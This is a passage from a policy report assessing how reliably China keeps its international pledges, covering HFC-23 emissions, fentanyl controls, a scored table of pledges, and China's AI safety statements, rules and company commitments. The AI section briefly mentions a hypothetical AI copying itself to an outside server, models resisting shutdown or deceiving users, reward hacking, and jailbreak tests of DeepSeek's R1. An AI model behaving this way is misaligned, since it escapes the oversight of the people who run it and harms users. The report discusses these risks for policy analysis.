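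Figures from countries other than China are also in doubt. Measured worldwide emissions were about 14,000 tonnes a year in 2022–24, but known sources account for only 1,500–3,500 tonnes. About 40% of the gap in 2023 came from eastern China. Measured emissions from South Korea and western Japan also exceeded what those governments reported, though by far less. India reports no emissions, and no station has recently taken air measurements to check this.

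The mismatch between measured and reported emissions was one of the more contentious subjects at the treaty members' November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a think tank that covers UN negotiations. The members invited governments to share their methods and encouraged more research. The response was mild partly because the rule is vague. Megumi Seki, head of the treaty's secretariat, told Inside Climate News in *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* that the treaty does not define "to the extent practicable" or set targets for cutting emissions. The United States, by contrast, limits HFC-23 emissions to 0.1% of the chemical a factory line makes.

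The rule is loose, so China can say it is complying even if the measurements are right. China has put resources behind Xi's promise, with a named agency, yearly inspections and now a standard method. The companies involved are also large, legal manufacturers, so closing them costs much more than closing an illegal CFC-11 workshop.

### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. By 2016 it was involved in more than 18,000 American overdose deaths a year, and much of it came from China by post. China had banned many versions one at a time, but chemists could change the molecule slightly and sell the new version legally until officials banned it too.

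On 1 December 2018, at a dinner with Trump in Buenos Aires, Xi agreed to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a single class. China announced the rule on 1 April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May. The class covers drugs made by changing specified parts of the fentanyl molecule, for example by replacing the "propionyl" group of atoms with a similar group, according to *Announcement to place all fentanyl-related substances under national control* (2019), a notice from the UN drugs office (UNODC). A drug made this way is now controlled even if nobody has made it before.

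A Chinese official said the change would "completely block the loopholes", the Los Angeles Times reported in *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019). The White House welcomed the change but said China also had to crack down on producers. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug policy specialist at the Brookings Institution, told NPR in *China To Close Loophole On Fentanyl After U.S. Calls For Opioid Action* (2019) that Beijing did not want the world to see it as a source of drugs. She also warned that other suppliers, most obviously India, would step in.

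China kept its fentanyl promise within five months, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply. Chinese sellers then supplied precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, to Mexican criminal groups, which made fentanyl themselves. American deaths involving synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, to about 74,000. The promise did not cover precursors, so China kept it as worded even though the problem it was meant to solve got worse.

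Fentanyl precursors are harder to control than the finished drug. Many have legal uses in medicines and other products, and a chemist who can't buy one can often make it from simpler ingredients. China began controlling two fentanyl precursors in February 2018, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's notice *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018). It has since added others but has not controlled precursors as a class.

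### Cooperation as a bargaining tool

On 5 August 2022 China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. It also suspended climate talks and several other channels. Xi agreed to restart the drug cooperation when he met President Joe Biden in California in November 2023. In return, Washington lifted trade restrictions on a forensic institute run by China's police ministry.

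| Date | Chinese action on fentanyl | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2018 to May 2019 | Promises class control and introduces it | Trade war talks |
| Aug 2022 | Suspends cooperation | Pelosi visits Taiwan |
| Nov 2023 | Restarts cooperation | Xi and Biden meet; Washington lifts the restrictions on the institute |
| Nov 2025 | Requires permits to export 13 precursors to the US, Mexico and Canada | Washington halves its fentanyl tariff |
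| May 2026 | Adds three precursors to the list | Trade truce continues |
| Sept 2026 | Expands the controls to require permits for 18 chemicals | Trump and Xi prepare to meet at the White House |

Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) noted that the latest step came days before the leaders' meeting. Governments often finish pending work before a summit, so the timing alone doesn't prove that Beijing was holding the controls back. A delay while cooperation was suspended is stronger evidence that it did so. In March 2022 a UN commission voted to put three more precursors under international control, but China did not control them until September 2024, after cooperation had restarted.

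Beijing blames the problem mainly on American demand for drugs and says it has done more than its obligations require. It has an enforcement body, the police ministry's narcotics control bureau. The bureau's head, Wei Xiaojun, said China had run several national campaigns against chemical smuggling, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close counter-narcotics communication, cooperation* (2026). In May 2026 the United States gave China information about two suspects in a case involving ingredients for synthetic cannabis. Chinese police linked the case to their own investigation and arrested 21 people in August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The same month, a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking drug precursors in a case based on a 2023 American tip.

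Outsiders can't measure fentanyl precursors as they can industrial gases. A few tonnes of fentanyl could supply the American market for a year, so the ingredients fit into a small number of shipping containers. Investigators depend on seizures, undercover purchases and court cases, which reveal only some of the trade. American overdose deaths have fallen a lot since mid-2023, and tighter supplies of Chinese chemicals may have contributed. But the decline began before cooperation restarted, and other causes, such as wider use of naloxone to reverse overdoses, could explain much of it.

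The new permits apply only to exports to the three North American countries, so a trader could try to ship the chemicals through a fourth. American officials will also need Chinese police to keep acting on their tips. The 2019 class ban stayed in force throughout the dispute over Taiwan because it was part of Chinese law, whereas Beijing could stop sharing information overnight. Few people in China use fentanyl, so suspending the cooperation did little harm at home and mostly hurt Americans.

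## How many pledges were kept, and what the kept ones share

The table compares 26 of the promises described so far. It covers promises whose deadlines have passed, that China met early, or that have run long enough to judge. It leaves out the electric-car targets because they were domestic until 2025. It includes the carbon-intensity target for 2021–25, which was also domestic, because it was the main step towards China's international pledge for 2030.

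A promise has a clear body in charge if one ministry, or the state's own buyers, was responsible for carrying it out. A promise is costly if it took money or power from provinces, large companies or the Communist Party. The carbon intensity pledge counts here as a promise to hold back. The last column applies only to promises China kept.

| Pledge | Type | Number and date | Clear body in charge | Outside measurement | Costly to a powerful interest | Met as worded | Resources followed | Likely without the pledge |
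|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity down 40–45% by 2020 | Hold back | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 15% non-fossil energy by 2020 | Build | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 300 GW of wind and solar by 2020 | Build | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20% non-fossil energy by 2030 | Build | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,200 GW of wind and solar by 2030 | Build | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
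| Forest stock up 6 billion cubic metres by 2030 | Build | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Strictly control" coal power projects | Hold back | Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| "Strictly limit" growth in coal use, 2021–25 | Hold back | Date | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No | – |
| Carbon intensity down 18%, 2021–25 | Hold back | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| No new coal plants abroad | Hold back | Neither | No | Yes | Some | Arguable | Partly | – |
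| Climate fund of 20 billion yuan | Build | Number | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | – |
| Finance for Africa, 2016–24 | Build | Both | No | No | No | Unknown | Yes | – |
| 2 billion vaccine doses in 2021 | Build | Both | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 billion more doses for Africa | Build | Number | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | – |
| $2 billion in pandemic aid | Build | Both | No | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | – |
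| WTO: lower tariffs, revise laws | Hold back | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| WTO: report subsidies | Neither | Date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | – |
| WTO: no forced technology transfer | Hold back | Neither | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Partly | – |
| WTO: carry out rulings | Hold back | Date | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | No |
| $200 billion of extra American purchases | Build | Both | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | – |
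| 12 million tonnes of soybeans in 2025 | Build | Both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hong Kong's autonomy until 2047 | Hold back | Date | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| End the domestic ivory trade | Hold back | Neither | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No CFC-11 production from 2010 | Hold back | Both | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | – |
| Destroy HFC-23 where practicable | Hold back | Neither | Yes | Yes | Some | Arguable | Yes | – |
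| Control all fentanyl-type drugs | Hold back | Neither | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### How the count changes with the test

China kept 12 of the 26 promises as worded and broke 8. Three can be argued either way, and outsiders can't tell whether China kept the other three. The 12 include the soybean purchase, which was a few weeks late, and the WTO rulings, where China had one major failure.

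Four of the kept promises largely overlap, because wind and solar farms also raise the non-fossil share of energy. Counting them as one leaves 9 kept and 8 broken, out of 23.

| Test | All 26 promises | 23, with the four energy targets counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Met as worded | 12 | 9 |
| Resources followed | 16 | 13 |
| Met, and unlikely without the pledge | 4 | 4 |

China's record looks best when judged by the resources it put behind its promises. Every promise it kept had money, staff or enforcement behind it, and so did four others: the 2021–25 carbon-intensity target, the CFC-11 ban, the HFC-23 rule and the finance for Africa. Only the two domestic coal promises and the promise on Hong Kong had no serious effort behind them.

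Very few kept promises clearly changed what China did. The four that probably did are the WTO rulings, the soybean purchase, the ivory ban and the fentanyl rule. In each case another government wanted the result and had something to offer or withhold, and the burden within China was fairly small. None of the four is a climate pledge, partly because Beijing sets its climate targets so cautiously.

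### What goes with a kept promise

The next table uses the shorter list of 23 promises. Each figure is the number of promises kept out of the group's total, which includes undecided ones.

| Feature | Kept, with the feature | Kept, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear body in charge | 8 of 13 | 1 of 10 |
| No cost to a powerful interest | 6 of 12 | 3 of 11 |
| Both a number and a date | 6 of 11 | 3 of 12 |
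| Outside measurement | 9 of 19 | 0 of 4 |
| Promise to build | 4 of 9 | 5 of 14 |

Kept and broken pledges differed most in whether a clear body was in charge. The only pledge China kept without one was the 2 billion vaccine doses, which manufacturers mostly sold. The body may not be why the other pledges were kept, since a government that means to deliver will give someone the job. But it still helps predict whether a pledge will be kept, because outsiders can usually see whether such a body exists long before the deadline.

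Whether a promise hurts a powerful interest matters most when nobody is in charge of keeping it. Five promises had no clearly responsible body and hurt a powerful interest at least somewhat: the two on domestic coal and those on coal plants abroad, technology transfer and Hong Kong. China clearly kept none of them.

In climate policy, China has kept pledges to build much more reliably than pledges to hold back. E3G's *China's 2025 NDC* (2025) contrasts years of record renewable construction with coal pledges on which China "consistently backslid". Across all subjects the difference is much smaller. China stopped the ivory trade because only a few small businesses lost out. An aid fund has no obvious opponents, but China fell far short on its climate fund, perhaps because few people in China gain from it. *Follow the Money* (Tsang, Schäpe and Hackbarth, 2023) estimated that China had delivered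 10% of the fund. Other experts said this was hard to judge without official updates, according to Climate Home News' *Confusion surrounds China's pledged climate finance towards the Global South*.

Promises with a number and a date did somewhat better, but China also kept its ivory and fentanyl promises, which had neither. Precise wording has a clearer effect on how promises fail. None of the three arguable promises has both a number and a date, so officials can defend a narrow reading of words like "new" or "practicable". The 2021–25 carbon-intensity target had both, so the government could not reinterpret the wording and instead changed how it measured carbon intensity.

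Outside measurement did not make China keep its promises. Anyone could track its coal plants and the American trade figures, and it still fell short on both. The strongest evidence that measurement helped is CFC-11, where scientists traced the gas and emissions fell, though inspectors may already have been closing some factories.

Several cases don't fit these patterns:

- The 2009 carbon-intensity pledge and the WTO tariff cuts hurt powerful companies, and China kept both. Beijing had left itself a margin on the first, and its premier wanted the second as a lever against state companies.
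- The $200 billion purchase promise had a number, a date and monthly trade data, and cost no powerful Chinese interest much. China bought none of the extra goods, but it had not chosen the target freely.
- The 2021–25 carbon-intensity target was binding, with a ministry in charge and quotas for every province, and China still missed it.

### What experts expect of China

Researchers have also tried to rate the credibility of pledges before the results are in. The best-known attempt, *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022), surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. Respondents rated how ambitious each country's Paris pledge was, given what the country could afford, and how likely the country was to keep it. They also rated their own countries, and the researchers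 grouped those answers by continent to encourage candour.

UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* ranked China second to Europe for the credibility of its climate pledges, ahead of Australia, South Africa and India. The United States and Brazil came last. The researchers found that the quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the differences than anything else. They thought experts trusted China and other non-democracies partly because their pledges were modest, and partly because their political systems make complicated national policies easier to carry out. They added that China's economic slowdown was helping it meet its goals.

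Survey respondents also rated the more ambitious pledges as more credible. This surprised Dannenberg, who told Inside Climate News in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that theory had led the team to expect the opposite. The result seems to contradict the argument that governments mostly keep easy promises, but the survey measures opinions, and a respondent who admires a government may rate both its ambition and its reliability highly.

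Institutions may explain differences between countries, but China had the same political system when it kept the solar target and broke the coal promise. Victor and colleagues found that the costs and benefits of cutting emissions did not help explain credibility, but they compared whole countries. The important question in China's record is which companies or provinces bear the cost.

The researchers finished the survey in 2020, when China's formal plan was still the one from 2015. Lumkowsky thought the American score was low partly because Trump was then president. A commentary on the survey published by Tsinghua University noted that poorer countries also scored well for expected compliance, and took this as a sign that experts expected rich countries to help pay.

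A later assessment was less favourable to China because it looked at laws and plans instead of reputation. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, asked three questions about each country's net-zero target:

- Is the target legally binding?
- Is there a credible plan for reaching it?
- Do current policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade?

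A country needed a good answer to all three to get a "higher" confidence rating, as the European Union did. About 90% of the targets got "lower" or "much lower". Insurance Journal (2023) reported that China and the United States were both in the "lower" group. These results can fit with the 2020 survey, since a country may be likely to meet a cautious 2030 target and still lack a convincing plan for its 2060 target. Climate Action Tracker also rates the design of China's 2060 target as "Poor".

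The most confident forecasts come from *China's Climate Transition Outlook 2025* (Shi, Schäpe and Qin, 2025), which surveyed 68 energy and climate experts, 53 of them in China. All but one expected China to meet or exceed its 2030 targets, and none expected it to miss the 2035 emissions target. When they answered, China was far behind on its 2025 carbon-intensity target.

The experts' other answers suggest they judged generously. Xi promised that emissions would peak before 2030, but 11 of the experts expected the peak in 2030 itself and another 6 expected it later. Only one expert predicted that China would miss its 2030 targets, so at least 16 must have expected it to meet them despite a late peak. Climate Action Tracker is also less sure about 2035. In its slower scenario, emissions end up only 5% below their peak, short of the promised 7–10%.

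### How other countries compare

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members of the G20, a group of large economies, keep the promises they make at summits. It scores each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then converts the average to a percentage, so a country that partly complied with every promise would score 50%.

China scored 77% for compliance with its promises from the 2024 G20 summit, the same as France and Germany and above the 70% average, according to *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). It complied fully with 8 of the 13 promises, partly with 4, and failed on one about women's employment. The United States scored 27%. For the 2023 summit, China scored 78%, below the 85% average, and the United States scored 94%, according to *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance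 Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024). From the 2016 summit to the 2024 one, China's scores stayed between 71% and 88% while American scores ranged from 27% to 94%, so China's compliance has been average but much steadier than that of the United States.

G20 promises are mostly less demanding than the ones in the table. In 2023 every member got full marks on a promise to cooperate in discussions about governing AI. The researchers also choose promises that members can act on within a year, which excludes long-term goals like carbon neutrality.

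The G20 data are more useful for testing which features matter, because they cover many more cases. Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, analysed 277 promises from 2008 to 2018. Compliance was about 12% higher when the wording was strongly binding and 15% lower when the promise had a specific date, probably because a deadline makes a promise harder to meet. It was almost 10% lower for promises that mentioned developing countries, which fits China's record on the climate fund and the African vaccines. But all the features they tested together explained only about 7% of the variation in compliance.

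*Global emissions trends and G20 status and outlook* (Kuramochi, den Elzen and Peters, 2020) found that China was one of eight G20 members on course to meet their climate pledges for 2020, out of 13 that had made them, counting the EU and Britain as one member. The other five, Canada, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and the United States, were not on course or not certain to be, though the fall in emissions during the pandemic was expected to bring the United States to its target. The paper warned that a country on course to meet its target has not necessarily done more than one that will miss.

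Rich countries' best-known broken promise is their 2009 pledge to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. They first passed that figure in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). The 2021 total was about $90 billion. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports a total of $136.7 billion for 2024, though this includes $30.5 billion of private money.

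That goal applied only to developed countries, so China had no obligation to contribute, according to WRI's *China's International Climate-Related Finance Provision and Mobilization for South-South Cooperation*. China voluntarily promised a fund of its own, about a thirtieth the size of one year's goal, and eight years later it had delivered perhaps a tenth of the money. Rich governments were late with money for poorer countries, but China did worse. China has been about as reliable as other large economies on emissions targets and summit promises.

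### Why the count is uncertain

China kept 9 of the 17 promises with clear results, but 17 is a very small sample. Even if it were a random sample of Chinese promises, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The sample isn't random either, because these promises became well known when a leader announced them, a foreign government complained or scientists found something odd. It leaves out small promises that officials quietly kept or forgot, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

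Many entries in the table are also judgements, which are easier to make once the result is known. Counting the narrow version of the overseas coal promise as the real one would add a success, and giving China no credit for slow compliance with WTO rulings would remove one.

The timing of deadlines favours China, because it can meet targets for building things years early. Three of the kept promises have 2030 deadlines, but harder ones due the same year, including the emissions peak and the 65% cut in carbon intensity, are not in the table yet. The 2035 emissions cut and carbon neutrality are due later. The next result will be on this year's soybean purchases.

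## China's AI safety statements and what stands behind them

None of the promises counted so far is about artificial intelligence. Chinese leaders began speaking regularly about AI safety only in 2023, and their most frequent message has been that people must keep control of the technology. The table lists the main civilian statements. Military AI, which Xi and Trump discussed in November 2026, is outside this report's scope. The September 2026 wording comes from The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and the November wording is a translation of the Chinese readout from Xinhua.

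| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| Nov 2023 | China, 27 other countries and the EU, Bletchley Declaration | AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through "unintended issues of control" |
| July 2024 | Communist Party Central Committee | "Institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
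| July 2025 | Chinese government, Global AI Governance Action Plan | Assess risks, manage AI by risk level and share information about threats (summarised) |
| Sept 2025 | Standards committee TC260, Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | "Trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (translated) |
| Oct 2025 | Party proposals for the 15th five-year plan | Strengthen AI governance and improve laws, policies and ethical guidelines (summarised) |
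| July 2026 | Chair's statement, World AI Conference | Find "the right balance between development and security" |
| Sept 2026 | Xi, White House | "Ensure the development of AI is always under human control" |
| Nov 2026 | Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen | China and the US should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (translated) |

Most of these statements are about what somebody should do. In 2023 Xi said developers had a duty to keep AI under control, and in 2026 he said China and the United States shared that duty. The clearest commitment by China's leaders to act themselves is the Party's July 2024 decision to set up oversight of AI safety. The Party gave itself until 2029 to complete all the reforms in that document.

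The Chinese word in these texts, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". The Party placed its 2024 promise in a passage on public safety, next to cybersecurity and biosecurity. Officials could keep that promise by policing deepfakes and politically sensitive content, without addressing loss of control over AI.

TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, has been more explicit. In the first version of its framework, in September 2024, it warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". In the second version, a year later, it made preventing loss of control a principle. A third version came out in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter reported the same month that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and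 the use of AI in biology. The frameworks are guidance, and companies cannot be fined for ignoring them.

China has been selective about which international AI statements it signs. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement there. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

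China's diplomacy puts more weight on access to AI than on safety. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi launched it a year later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference chair's statement, published in Beijing Review, called for "urgent actions" on the uneven distribution of AI resources and power. Its first points cover innovation, the use of AI across industries, open-source software and data, and the word "controllable" in those points refers only to data.

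### Whether the dialogue with the United States has met

The dialogue with Washington is the easiest of these promises to check, because it had a date. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but never held a second round. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to restart the talks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials thought such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

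On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York, under which each country would warn the other about serious AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's Commerce Ministry then said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs the trade talks for China, led the dialogue.

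Beijing accepted the proposal within a week. After Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a communication channel for incidents. The two governments' versions differ slightly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

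Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government explained which incidents would require an alert. Suppose an AI system at a Chinese company copies itself to an outside server during a test, and engineers delete the copy within an hour. Beijing would have to alert Washington if the channel covers every loss of control, but not if it covers only incidents that cause damage abroad. Without a definition, either country could stay silent and still claim to have kept its promise.

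Some people close to the Chinese side saw the problem. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested an agenda for November, which appears in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a Chinese financial news site. It proposed that the two countries:

- agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control
- settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report one
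- give other countries more of a say in the discussion

The account warned that the alert system must not remain a verbal promise. It also cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said time had been short in September and the specifics would have to wait until November.

Beijing said less in public. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, without naming it. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later there was still no public information about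 who would staff the alert channel.

Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, when they met in Shenzhen during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation. Xi's sentence about human control comes from this meeting. When Xi addressed all the APEC leaders, he encouraged the broad use of AI and promised $20 million for APEC cooperation, according to Xiong's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026).

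Five days later Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. The deadline has since passed, and neither government appears to have announced a meeting by early December, though officials may have met quietly or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. By contrast, the trade council that the two countries set up this year held its first meeting on 13 November.

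Washington may be as responsible for the delay as Beijing. Trump opposes new limits on AI, and on 16 November his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The summit would be an obvious occasion to announce a new date.

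Abiri made the more basic criticism that an alert system helps only after something has gone wrong. He therefore thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### What the statements lack

The next table shows whether each statement has the features that helped turn other Chinese pledges into action. "No" means Beijing has published nothing of the kind. The last row is a domestic rule, included for comparison.

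| Statement or rule | Number | Date | Body in charge | Own budget | Officials judged by it | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Party decision on AI oversight | No | 2029 | No | No | No | No |
| Action plan of 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Safety Governance Framework | No | No | Author, but no enforcer | No | No | No |
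| 15th five-year plan, on AI safety | No | 2030 | No | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | No | The organisation itself | Unclear | No | No |
| Dialogue with the United States | No | Nov 2026 | He Lifeng's trade team | No | No | Partly |
| Registration of chatbots | Yes | Since 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |

None of the 21 indicators in the five-year plan measures AI safety. A provincial governor can therefore fail an assessment over coal but not over an unsafe AI model. Beijing doesn't publish everything it assigns to ministries, so it may have given them internal instructions about AI oversight, but outsiders can't see those instructions and so can't count on them.

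China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local governments quickly wrote their own plans to meet these targets. Officials therefore have a measurable reason to spread AI, but no comparable reason to limit it.

### The rules that Beijing enforces

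The government does enforce some AI rules, mostly about content. Under regulations that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and local offices were still adding services in September 2026, when Shanghai approved two, according to Yicai.

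A TC260 standard from 2024 explains how to pass:

- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk.
- It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90%.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions.

A model fails if it gives more than 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. The list of risks begins with threats to state power and to "core socialist values", and also covers discrimination, commercial secrets and privacy. The questions only test what a model will say, so it could pass every part of the test and still deceive its users or resist being shut down.

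The regulator also removes products that break the rules. In the first stage of a campaign in 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products and deleted about 960,000 pieces of content. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and video. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical rules for AI and monitoring risks more closely. China still has no general AI law, but AI Safety in China reported in October 2026 that experts were circulating drafts of one.

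These rules suggest that Beijing can control AI companies when it wants to. It has a regulator, a test with a pass mark and the power to keep a product off the market. Controlling public speech is a long-standing priority of the Communist Party, so officials needed no foreign pledge to act on it. The same system could also cover the risk of losing control of AI if the regulator added suitable tests. Testing for that risk would be harder than checking a model's answers, because a developer has to watch what the model does over many steps, and researchers do not agree on which results should block a release.

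### Safety institutes without inspectors

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It has mostly represented Chinese experts at international meetings. It has no legal power to demand access to a company's models, and it has not announced a budget.

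The Chinese association's British counterpart also lacks legal power and relies on companies' cooperation, but it started with £100 million and hired its own technical staff to test models. The Chinese association depends on what its members are willing to do.

Some of those members do serious work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government support, published a framework with Concordia in 2025 that sets two kinds of limits on dangerous abilities. A model that passes a "yellow line" needs extra safeguards, and one that passes a "red line" should not be developed or released until its developers reduce the risk. The laboratory has tested Chinese and foreign models against these limits and published the results, but companies are free to ignore the limits.

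### Whether companies kept their promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, protect data, tell the public more about their models, support research on advanced risks and do "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses before users do. The commitments have no deadlines, and the companies don't have to publish proof that they kept them.

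In January 2025, a month after signing, DeepSeek released its R1 model without publishing any safety results. It added some in September, when *Nature* published its paper on the model. The same month, an American government testing centre reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. The centre is part of a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but private testers had also found R1 easy to manipulate. These results suggest that the promise had little effect on the product, but they don't prove that DeepSeek broke it, because a company can hold red-teaming exercises and still release a model with weak safeguards.

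Zhipu made a more precise promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Along with Western companies, it agreed to publish, by February 2025, a safety framework that explained when it would judge a model too dangerous to release. It missed the deadline, as did some Western signatories.

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, raised its safety grades for Zhipu and DeepSeek from an F in July 2025 to a D that December. No company scored above a C+ in either round.

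Chinese companies did more safety work in 2026. AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, which lets a developer look for problems before everyone has access. Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. DeepSeek worked on "reward hacking", in which a model learns to satisfy the letter of its training goal by cheating.

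Thirteen companies also made promises in 2026 about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. These promises are more relevant to loss of control than the 2024 ones, because an agent can take actions as well as give bad answers. It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept them.

Many Chinese companies also release their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. If a company later finds that a model has a dangerous ability, it can warn users, but neither the company nor the regulator can withdraw the copies. Supporters of open release argue that outside researchers find more faults when they can inspect a model, and the 2026 conference in Shanghai encouraged open source "in a responsible manner". But releasing weights makes it much harder for China to ensure that AI "always" stays under human control.

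### What Concordia's tests found

Concordia provides the best regular outside measurement, testing leading Chinese and Western models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, it reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

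An index of this kind can rise without safeguards getting worse, because it reflects both what a model can do and how safely it behaves. As a simplified example, suppose a model can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks and behaves badly in 30% of safety tests. Multiplying the two gives a risk score of 6. If the next model can complete 60% of the tasks and still behaves badly in 30% of the tests, the risk score triples to 18 even though safety hasn't changed.

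Part of the August jump may also come from a change in method, since Concordia launched a new version of its testing platform on 19 July. The results show that three years of official statements about human control have not produced steady progress on the problem in the models Concordia tests. Those include Western models as well as Chinese ones, so the results don't show that China is doing worse than other countries.

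The tests are voluntary. Concordia can test any model open to the public, but it can't see what a company uses internally, and no company has to act on a bad result. Climate researchers are better able to check Beijing's claims, because they can compare them with fuel statistics, satellite images and air samples.

### Spending on safety and on growth

China publishes no national total for spending on AI safety, while its spending on AI growth is large and often public.

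| Purpose | Who | Amount |
|---|---|---|
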